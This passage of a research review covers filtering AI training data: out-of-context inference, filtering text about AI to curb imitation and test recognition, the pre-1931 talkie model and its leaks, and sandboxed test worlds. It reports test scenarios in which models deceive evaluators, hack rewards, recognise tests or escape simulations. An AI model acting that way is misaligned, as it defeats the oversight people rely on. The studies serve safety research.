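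A year later, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined Google's Gemma 3 12B after similar training, in which they had kept the original weights fixed and trained a small add-on module. They recorded what the module added to the model's activations on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and found that nearly all the additions lay along a single line. In effect, the module had learned a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the activations in one direction.

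They then trained steering vectors without the module, and these worked about as well on most tasks. For the city task, they added the vector only where the code name appeared. They hypothesize that the model already has an internal representation of, say, Tokyo, connected to the other things it knows about Tokyo, and that training finds a vector that pushes the code name towards that representation. This would explain why the model can answer questions about food as well as distance.

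Some of Wang and colleagues' results complicate this account. Different training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function. The learned vectors also bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the real name and the code name. When they trained modules in every layer instead of just one, the model showed almost no out-of-context reasoning about cities or functions.

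If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the comparison with filtering. GPT-3.5's original training data already included text about Paris, and the fine-tuning data left out only which code name stood for the city. The model therefore had to connect a new label to a familiar concept, whereas a model trained on filtered data may lack the concept.

### From these experiments to the failure of filtering

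The argument against filtering is that a model can recover the removed facts by combining clues in the remaining text. Such clues plausibly exist for most subjects, but the evidence that models can combine them comes only from experiments under favourable conditions, with thousands of documents about each fact, all in a similar format, using the same name and roughly consistent. After filtering, the clues to a missing fact might be few, contradictory and spread across texts that use different names for the same thing. A broad filter, like the one in Deep Ignorance, also removes much related material that might have contained clues.

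A dangerous project also requires many facts. If it takes ten, and a model infers each one independently with the 56% success rate from the city test, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.56¹⁰, or about 0.3%. At 95% per fact, it would be about 60%. Real steps aren't independent, and a person could check some of them, but the result still depends heavily on how reliable each inference is.

Other studies also suggest that these inferences are unreliable. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes models trained on simple relations such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then tested on whether *a* < *c*. They mostly beat chance but did not reason consistently. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that the mechanism behind correct inferences also produces false ones, because it works by associating concepts. A model trained on filtered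 data might therefore fill a gap with a confident mistake, and a user who needed its help might not notice.

Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety, although they added that the variety of ordinary training text could help as well as hinder such inferences.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Evans considers a series of 2025 blog posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt a notable update. In one, Greenblatt reports that recent models can combine two or three learned facts without writing out the steps. This task differs from finding the pattern behind thousands of observations, but the finding suggests that results from GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to current models. The city test also barred models from reasoning in writing. In ordinary use, a filtered model could recall the fragments it knows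 and reason through them at length, so it might work out more of what was withheld than these experiments suggest.

The experiments show that deleting every statement of a fact from the training data does not guarantee that a model won't know it. They don't establish how often a model would recover a fact from a real filtered dataset.

A filtered model's knowledge of a withheld fact doesn't prove that the model inferred it, because the filter may have missed a document that states it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. To show inference, researchers would have to search the remaining data for direct statements of the fact. They could then retrain the model without the suspected clues and check whether it still knew the fact.

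### Models that describe their own tendencies

A model can also draw conclusions about itself from its training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to choose risky options in financial decisions, using examples that never mentioned risk. Evans recounts that the model then described itself as "risk-loving". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced this kind of self-description with a very small add-on module, and found that a single steering vector could reproduce the full effect.

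Wang and colleagues examined the same kind of model and found a possible reason. In one trained to choose safe options, the vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering", along with words for reduction in Chinese and Russian. It also pointed towards "clarinet", which is harder to explain. A push towards the concept of caution could change both the model's choices and its description of itself, so the model would not need to observe its own behaviour to describe it.

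Self-descriptions can also change as training changes the model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data known to make it broadly harmful, and then on other data known to reverse the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves significantly more harmful than the original model and the repaired versions rated themselves.

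Models seem much worse at describing their ordinary behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared their answers with measured behaviour on nine tests. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than smaller models at predicting their own behaviour.

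These findings are compatible. Betley's and Vaugrante's teams had trained their models strongly towards one tendency shortly before asking about it. Blandfort and Pawar asked about finer differences that no recent training had emphasised, such as which school subjects make a model give in most easily. They suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text and describe that picture when asked about themselves.

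### Inferring that a subject is missing

Filtering doesn't push a model towards any new tendency, so the risk-loving result gives little reason to expect a filtered model to describe the gap in its knowledge. The city experiment is also an imperfect parallel, because its clues were documents in the training data. Filtering removes documents, and a model learns only from the text it gets. Some traces would remain, though. Surviving papers might cite deleted ones, and a news story might mention a field whose technical literature has been removed. A model could know that a field exists and who works in it while knowing almost none of its content.

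A model may also work out a withheld fact by recognising which description from its training fits what it sees. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, but not on examples of their replies. "Pangolin" always answers in German, "Albatross" gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and "Axolotl" uses words that begin with vowels. The team then started a conversation in which the model appeared to have already answered in one of these styles, and asked the model its name.

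GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples and at least 84% of the time after one or more German answers, so the German text explains only part of the higher figure. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

By analogy, a model that has read about developers filtering biology text might notice that it fails biology questions and conclude that it is one of the filtered models. A model estimating its own knowledge cutoff similarly has to judge where its knowledge ends. But a model can have trouble telling whether a gap in its knowledge is deliberate or ordinary.

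These experiments asked models about cities, chatbot names and their own tendencies. They did not test whether a model could infer that someone had removed a subject from its training, but researchers could adapt the chatbot test to find out. They could train a filtered model and its comparison model on descriptions of several invented developers, each of which removes a different subject from its models' training. They could then show each model its own scores across many subjects and ask which developer made it. The filtered model would have to pick the right developer more often than the comparison model did to show that it had inferred the removal. To test whether it could notice the gap on its own, researchers would have to leave out the scores.

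## Removing text about AI from training data

A model can recognise itself in descriptions of AI systems only if it has read some. Ordinary training data contains many, from novels about murderous computers to papers on how researchers test models and what they expect to go wrong. Some researchers have proposed removing part of this text before training, for two separate reasons.

One reason is that a model may imitate the AI behaviour it reads about. Developers have a model respond as an AI assistant, and if the AI systems in its training data mostly lie or resist being shut down, it may predict the same of the character it is playing. The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, called attention to this risk, which researchers now call *self-fulfilling misalignment*. (A misaligned system acts on aims its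 developers did not intend.)

The other reason is that a model may recognise tests it has read about. To behave well only when someone is checking, a model needs to know that developers test models before release, what the tests look like and what the testers hope to see. Much of this is public, and a few research sites hold a large share of it, so a filter could easily find most of it. A very capable model might work out the rest, but supporters of filtering think trying it has little downside.

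Preventing a model from imitating bad AI behavior can conflict with preventing it from recognizing tests. A developer concerned only with imitation would remove stories about treacherous machines but could keep a paper on test design, which would have to be removed to prevent test recognition. Adding text about well-behaved AI might also reduce imitation of bad behavior, but that text may describe the situations that safety tests use, which could help the model recognize them.

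### The alignment-pretraining study

Nearly all the evidence concerns imitation, and most of it comes from one study, *Alignment Pretraining*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI in the training data. Their unfiltered comparison model is the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, but with a different final phase of training.

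Their filter uses a blocklist and no classifier. It removes any document that mentions, for example, OpenAI, HAL 9000 or large language models, and any document that combines a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". They designed it to catch all 230 sample documents about misaligned AI or hostile non-human minds while removing less than 10% of the training data. It removed 9.3% of the text from the main training phase. This included a lot of ordinary technical writing, because terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" often triggered the filter.

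The team also had language models write about 15 million documents, ranging from research papers to film plot summaries, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in about half of them and badly in the rest. The team added either the good half or the bad half to a model's training data, where it made up about 1% of the total.

The test of behaviour used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from published material on AI safety. Each question includes a statement that the model is an AI, a description of a situation and a choice of two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The score is the share of questions on which the model picks the misaligned action, so guessing would give 50%. Of the questions, 2,671 came from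 articles and podcasts and have matching synthetic documents. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and have no matching documents, so they show whether an effect spreads to new situations.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, with badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
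| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Filtered, with well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% | 16% |
| Unfiltered, with badly behaved AI added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Unfiltered, with well-behaved AI added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions, as the imitation theory predicts. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it far more, and doing both made only a small further difference. Tice and colleagues conclude that the gains from filtering don't justify the complexity or the loss of useful text.

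The 14-point difference calls for caution because the unfiltered model's 45% is close to guessing, and that model was also the most likely to favour an option because of its position. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so choosing by position pushes a score towards 50%. For most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. I roughly estimate that if the filtered model had picked the first option 60% of the time but otherwise behaved the same, it would have scored about 35%. Position could therefore explain about four of the 14 points, but probably not all 14.

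The team could also afford only one training run for each condition, at about $35,000 each, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between identical runs. The filter removed so much besides stories about bad AI that the study can't show which removals changed the rates.

Documents about badly behaved AI had a much larger effect when the team added them at the end of training. When the team spread them throughout training, the rate rose by six points on the article questions and hardly at all on the textbook questions. When the team put a much smaller number into the last 1% of training, the rate rose to 74% on the article questions and 68% on the textbook questions.

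### What survived later training

The team then gave the main models identical *post-training*, including the chat training that Deep Ignorance skipped. They fine-tuned each model on 2.15 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models to four points. When the prompt also said "You are an AI assistant", the gap was about ten points, because the unfiltered model's rate rose from 35% to 41% while the filtered model's barely changed. That fits the imitation theory, since the reminder would affect a model more if it had been trained on a lot of text about how AI systems behave.

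The theory doesn't easily explain why the model that had read about badly behaved AI throughout training ended up choosing misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered one, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Exposure only at the very end had no such benefit, and that model still chose misaligned actions 46% of the time after post-training.

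The team also fine-tuned the finished models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions, as a company might when adapting a model to its own work. The rates stayed roughly the same as after post-training. An earlier version of the study, which used about 120 million tokens, reported that this kind of fine-tuning undid much of what post-training had achieved in the unfiltered model. Whether the effects of post-training last therefore seems to depend on details that the team has not isolated.

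The questions are another limitation, because a capable model can easily see which answer the tester wants. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when prompted to answer as a misaligned AI. These results also show that the questions are clear. Another problem is that the synthetic documents closely resemble the questions. When the team used fiction instead, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, the models improved much less.

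OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a blog post from March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same number about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason through problems, without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests, such as whether a model cheats on an impossible coding task, the kind of document made no consistent difference. On conversational tests, the copies trained on either set of documents did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither, and on one of those tests the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AI did best.

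Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of later training can override what a model has learned from documents. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter of principles rather than for profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples instead showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter when asked about it, so a tester who only asked questions would have missed the change.

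*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from training on documents that discuss the rules a developer has written for its model. Two models with identical later fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which rules the documents discussed. These three studies all add text, and none tests a filter on a larger model, so the evidence that removing text reduces imitation still comes from a single pair of 6.9-billion-parameter models.

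### The case for leaving the text in

When Tice and colleagues posted an early version of their study online, one commenter objected that filtering might help at first but do harm later. The objection concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Grading is never perfect, so training will sometimes reward a hack. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often, but if it does stumble on a hack, it may lack the background to understand why people object or to correct itself. The commenter thought the same problem would appear in many other areas, because filtering would also remove most of what people have written about good and bad behaviour by an AI.

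The disagreement depends on two probabilities:

P(broad misalignment from hacking) = P(hack) × P(broad misalignment | hack)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfiltered model learns to hack in 10% of training runs and becomes broadly misaligned in 20% of those, or 2% of all runs. If a filter halves the hacking rate to 5% but raises the misalignment rate among hacking runs to 50%, the total is 2.5% of all runs, which is slightly worse. A study that measures only how often the filtered model hacks, or how it answers questions before this training, would miss this increase.

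The second probability could also go down. A model with no concept of reward hacking might treat an exploit as another way to solve a task and draw no conclusion about what kind of AI it is.

A member of the team replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. They gave a different reason, that a model trained without it would reason poorly about AI and be less useful for safety research or advising policymakers. The team preferred to keep the text and teach the model to play a new character, named with an invented token and unconnected to fictional AI systems. The commenter agreed that this could work in theory but expected the model's general beliefs about AI to shape the character anyway.

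The evidence on the objection that ignorance makes a model more fragile is indirect. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice, which is known to make models harmful in unrelated ways. All four main models became harmful in this way, and the filtered one was not consistently better or worse than the others. That counts a little against the objection, but the test didn't involve reward hacking. The lower rate for the model trained on text about bad AI throughout suggests, however, that exposure has some benefit.

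Supplying context in documents may not be enough either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents does not protect it against the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses a different kind of document, which describes misbehaviour in detail but ties it to one training mode named by an invented token. The paper reports some success in confining the misbehaviour to that mode in a 120-billion-parameter model. To test the objection itself, researchers would have to put a filtered model and its comparison model through the same flawed reinforcement learning, and compare only the runs in which both learned to hack.

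### Would a filtered model recognise fewer tests?

Tice and colleagues prefer adding text as a way to prevent imitation, but they still see a use for filtering. They note that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model infer when someone is reading it. In a later study, researchers at Geodesic Research (where several members of Tice's team work) and Redwood Research trained models from scratch and report that filtering can greatly reduce this general kind of knowledge while preserving general knowledge of machine learning.

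Removing text about oversight doesn't necessarily make a model less able to recognise a test, because a quiz format can reveal one even to a model that has never read about AI evaluation. The model could also find the removed papers through web search, the same open-book weakness as in Deep Ignorance. And a developer that wants help with safety research may have to teach the model the removed material. Supporters of filtering suggest screening the model first and fine-tuning it on that material only if it seems safe, but the developer would then be using a fine-tuned version that the screening didn't cover.

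No published study appears to have measured evaluation awareness before and after filtering of this kind. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes closest in design. It tracks evaluation awareness through successive stages of training in the Olmo 3 models, but does not compare filtered with unfiltered data.

The gap also affects the evidence on imitation. OpenAI warns that documents about AI behaviour might improve test scores by making a model better at recognising tests, without changing how it behaves otherwise. One document it reproduces is a story in which an AI monitor checks another AI's code, a real method of oversight. A model that has read thousands of such stories may have learned to behave well, or to recognise when researchers are checking. Conversely, the filtered model may have become worse at spotting tests, in which case its answers could be a better guide to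 its ordinary behaviour than the unfiltered model's are to its own.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could compare evaluation awareness in the filtered and unfiltered versions. Models this small may be poor at recognizing evaluations regardless of their training data, in which case finding no difference would be weak evidence about larger models.

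## Talkie: a model trained only on text from before 1931

In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Filtering by date seems easier than filtering out a subject such as biology or AI, because nobody writing in 1925 could describe 1945, whereas someone has to judge which text belongs to a subject. They meant talkie to know nothing about later events, but it still learned some later facts.

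Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) say in *Introducing talkie* that talkie is the largest "vintage" language model they know of. They collected 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. Their talkie-lm page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers a base model that only continues text, a chat version, and a modern comparison model.

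Other teams have built models with early cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT's makers wanted to make forecasts without hindsight.

### Experiments that need an ignorant model

If a model has never read about an event, researchers can measure how unexpected the event is to it. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and computed a score for each:

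surprisingness = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes

Here P(text) is the probability the model gives to the description, and a byte is about one character. The score rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement in *A Language Model from 1913*, using events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie's base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. That difference makes a 100-character description of a later event about 100 trillion times less probable than one of an earlier event. The figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the centuries. Some of talkie's rise probably comes from new words such as "transistor" rather than from the events themselves.

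Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on no text about digital computers could learn to program. They put a few sample programs in the prompt and gave several vintage models 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a test of Python programming. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though their results improved slowly with model size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to a sample. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

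A harder experiment would test whether a model can make a discovery. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A single later physics textbook in the training data could spoil that test, though it would hardly matter to someone studying Edwardian prose.

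### The modern twin

The comparison model has talkie's architecture and used the same amount of computation in training, but its text came from FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Talkie does worse than this model on standard tests. The two perform similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but the gap is wider on tests of knowledge. That gap roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

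In an invented example, a test has 100 four-option questions, 40 of them about subjects from after 1930, such as the Moon landings. The twin gets 60% right on both the older and the newer subjects. Talkie gets 30 of the 60 older questions right and another ten by guessing on the newer ones, so it scores 40% and trails the twin by 20 points. Without the 40 newer questions, the twin still scores 60% but talkie scores 50%, so the gap falls to ten points.

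Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining difference. Every text from before 1931 started on paper, and the software that turns scanned pages into text makes many mistakes. In their experiments, models trained on the software's output learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

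The tests' modern English might also put Talkie at a disadvantage. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. To check whether wording matters, Luo and colleagues rewrote part of this test in the prose of an earlier century. The modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 54%, while their own model, TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913, rose from 36% to 40%. Talkie went from 51% to 52%, which is within chance variation, so wording does not seem to explain much of its gap on that test.

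The training texts of Talkie and its twin differ in date, subject and number of garbled words, so the gap in performance between the models can't be attributed to the date limit alone. This makes the twin a looser comparison than the unfiltered model in Deep Ignorance, which shared nearly all its training text with the filtered models.

### How later text got in

To enforce the cutoff, the team built a classifier that looks for anachronisms in each document using *n-grams*, which are short runs of words. A document that mentions the "United Nations Security Council" cannot date from 1930. "President Roosevelt" is less helpful because it appears in many genuine old newspapers, where it refers to Theodore Roosevelt, who was president from 1901 to 1909.

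The classifier has to catch modern documents that a library has misdated and old documents that contain a later introduction or footnote. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition, where nearly all the text is still from before 1931.

The announcement illustrates the result with the same question as the earlier example of five models: who was president of the United States in 1936? The model named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three New Deal laws, two of them with the wrong year. A well-informed reader in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who had just won re-election as governor of New York. Nobody could have guessed the names of the laws, so text from after 1930 must have leaked into the training data.

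It isn't clear which version gave that answer. According to the announcement's text, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version contained information about Roosevelt's presidency, but the caption attributes the answer to the 13-billion-parameter version. Luo and colleagues recorded the larger version's chat model describing the start of the New Deal in 1933, so it apparently contained some of this information too. Levine and colleagues say that the larger version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

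Yet The Decoder reports that, when asked whether another world war was coming, talkie answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and then warned of remaining tensions in Europe. A tester who asked only that question might have concluded that the limit on its knowledge had worked.

Even a very good filter lets a lot of modern text into a corpus of 260 billion tokens. If one token in 100,000 came from after the cutoff, the corpus would include 2.6 million modern tokens, or roughly 20 books.

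Luo and colleagues could trace some of their model's leaks because they had the training text. Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 had leaked into TypewriterLM, and information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had leaked into an earlier version. Both facts appeared in long-running publications that the library catalogue dated by their first year. The likely source for the Civil Rights Act was a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. Outsiders could not trace talkie's leaks this way at its release because its training data was not public. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, noted that the weights were openly licensed and hoped that the team would release the training data later.

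### Counting the leaks

To compare historical models, Luo and colleagues asked each one the same 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the correct year and some correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail.

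| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Talkie, base model | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, main chat version | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

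Talkie's 0.9% is low, at about nine events out of 1,025. But a low score is evidence of little leakage only if the model can recall what was in its training text. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage on this test, but it could also recall almost nothing about its own period. An earlier version of that model still produced the modern phrase "Digitized by Google".

Talkie missed nearly half of the earlier events even by the relaxed standard. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, its training data would cover about 1.7% of the later events. The true share is probably higher, because a leaked event may appear in a single footnote, while many books cover the French Revolution. Talkie also seems to recall leaked facts in some runs but not others, since the New Deal answer came from a previous run of the test and doesn't appear in the final strict score.

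### Modern models in the chat training

Turning a base model into a chatbot requires example conversations with chatbots, and there are none from before 1931. Levine and colleagues first made pairs of instructions and responses from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Next, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's answers to new prompts, and trained talkie to give answers more like the ones rated higher. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

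They concede that this made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in numbered lists, like a web article. They hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges. Modern software for reading scanned pages poses a similar problem, because it sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcription.

It is harder to say whether Claude also taught talkie facts. In Luo and colleagues' test, the chat version recalled six times as many earlier events as the base model by the relaxed standard, and three times as many later ones. This looks more like better question answering than new knowledge of modern history, but the handful of later events is too few to be sure. Even without stating facts, a judge could reinforce leaked knowledge by rewarding answers that happen to use it.

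*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states that leakage disappears only if both the pretraining text and the instruction examples predate the cutoff. To try to meet this condition for TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues built every response from a single passage written before 1913, allowing only words from that passage plus common ones such as "the". This keeps modern vocabulary out of the responses, but Claude, a modern model, still wrote the first thousand instructions.

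*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) instead uses a modern model to screen ready-made examples and keep the "timeless" ones. The instructions it gives that model classify "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless because the fact won't change. But React 18 is software from 2022, so such an example would still teach a model with an earlier cutoff about something after its cutoff.

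### Whether talkie can find its own cutoff

Landymore, in *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, quotes a post by Duvenaud from 27 April 2026. Duvenaud wrote that the talkie models have no system prompt (standing instructions that might have given them the date) and are "not smart enough yet (as far as we can tell)" to work out their cutoff by introspection. This is a developer's impression, and Duvenaud gave no method or score. No controlled test of whether talkie or a similar historical model can work out its cutoff this way appears to have been published.

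The nearest evidence comes from modern models. van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested them in two ways. One test gives a model the words "In 1960 there" and checks which verb it expects next. The model's implied current year is the first year *y* for which

P(was or were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are or will | "In *y* there")

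Across 13 base models, this estimated year was within about ten months of the end of the training data on average. An older method, which relies on how well a model predicts dated text, was off by 2.7 years.

In the other test, the model states the year directly, for example by continuing a story that begins "The year is". Base models did poorly. The smaller version of OLMo 2, whose data ended in 2023, gave an average of 2011, and its answers varied by about 15 years between prompts. After chat training it answered 2023 every time. But when van Adrichem and colleagues moved all the years in the chat examples forward by 200, the model gave its year as 2223, while its verbs still indicated 2022. The stated year came largely from the chat examples, not from the model examining what it knew.

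This suggests another reading of Duvenaud's remark. Talkie's failure may have less to do with intelligence than with its chat training, in which there was no reason to mention 1930. The team's example manuals date from 1859 to 1914, so talkie might well place itself too early. That guess fits one of its answers about 2026, which described steamships that would link London and New York in ten days, although the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five.

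Talkie's verbs might still switch tense for dates close to 1930. If they did, an outsider could infer the training cutoff from the switch, even though the model could not report it.

If talkie correctly answered that its knowledge ends in 1930, that would not show it had recognised a restriction, because every model's knowledge ends somewhere. To recognise one, it would have to infer that it was running long after 1930 and that someone had withheld text from the years in between. It has a few clues, including stray facts about the United Nations and users' questions about 2026.

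### Cannell's worlds without computers

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jake Cannell (2022) proposed relying on this kind of ignorance to test much more capable systems. AI agents of roughly human ability would be raised inside simulated worlds, which he called simboxes. These worlds would resemble the distant past or a fantasy novel, with magic in place of technology. The agents would compete and cooperate, and eventually face a serious moral choice. In one scenario, the winner can either give up its own life to bring everyone else back or rule forever over a world without them. Human judges would watch from outside, and almost no outside information would enter the worlds.

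Cannell thought that these agents would be even less likely to discover the simulation than people are to discover that they live in one. They would lack the words and concepts needed to suspect it, such as "computation" and "simulation". Their senses would fit the simulated world, so our world would look strange and unreal to them. He also thought that a mind's abilities depend heavily on what it can learn from others, so an Einstein born in a village in 400 BCE might at best have become a Plato, and more likely a farmer.

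Cannell acknowledged in a footnote that the argument has a limit, because a superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer the rough shape of the outside world from a single lifetime in the simulation. He expected this to take about as much computing as a whole civilisation does, which the people running the simulation would notice. He also did not want to put an agent that had already read the internet into a simbox, because it might escape and its awareness would ruin the test.

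In *Blog post review* (2022), Bayesian Investor was sympathetic but doubted that anyone would have the resources to simulate a realistic enough world. A simulated village might expose a psychopath, but testers would need many more inhabitants to see how an agent treats outsiders. A small world might also make the agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. But in a world that seemed vast, the agent might try to build planet-sized computers and find that they didn't work. Cannell's answer was to design worlds whose physics does not allow computers.

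Keeping outside information away would add to the work. In a review, Bayesian Investor asked how much fiction security-minded authors would have to write to fill many rich worlds without revealing any of that information. Bayesian Investor was fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if that were their top priority, but less confident if they had to balance it against other goals.

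Readers also disputed the assumption that a simbox would have too little computing power to produce a dangerously clever agent. One pointed out that an AI better than people at programming might fit far more intelligence into the same hardware. Another agreed, and preferred to limit the agent's capabilities and learning rate rather than hope that intelligence would continue to require a lot of computing power.

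Talkie's leaks support the worry about information. Its makers had a clear rule and a strong reason to enforce it, but modern facts still reached the model through catalogue errors and footnotes. A simbox built from scratch would not have those weaknesses. But Cannell expected language models to help generate the worlds, and suggested that the simplest simbox could be a text adventure run by a language model, whose training text would include material about computers and simulations. Claude's influence on talkie's manner shows that a modern model can unintentionally affect a restricted one.

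The leaks don't show that an agent would notice them or draw the right conclusion. If Duvenaud is right, talkie has encountered several facts from after 1930 without working out its date. This is only weak evidence about Cannell's agents, which would be far more capable. Talkie's makers were still planning a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Talkie also isn't ignorant in the way Cannell wanted, because text from before 1931 includes Plato's cave and Descartes's deceiving demon, which both suggest that the visible world might be false.

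Cannell was more worried about religion than about escape. An agent that believes a god will judge its life has a reason to behave well whatever its real motives, just like a model that recognises a safety test. Human societies have repeatedly arrived at that belief without any leak from outside, and he admitted that a simbox would need careful design to prevent it. Even perfect filtering of talkie's data would not have helped with this, because text from before 1931 includes many sermons.

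## Unlearning, and how outsiders can detect it

Retraining a large model from scratch on filtered data usually costs too much, so unlearning trains the finished model a little further instead. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the unwanted text. By that definition, unlearning is a cheaper attempt to imitate the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

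Some of the demand for unlearning comes from the law. Zhang and colleagues point to privacy laws in the European Union and California that let people ask for their data to be deleted, and a model may have memorised some of that data. Developers may also want to remove copyrighted novels, or hazardous knowledge of the kind WMDP measures.

### Forgetting one set and keeping another

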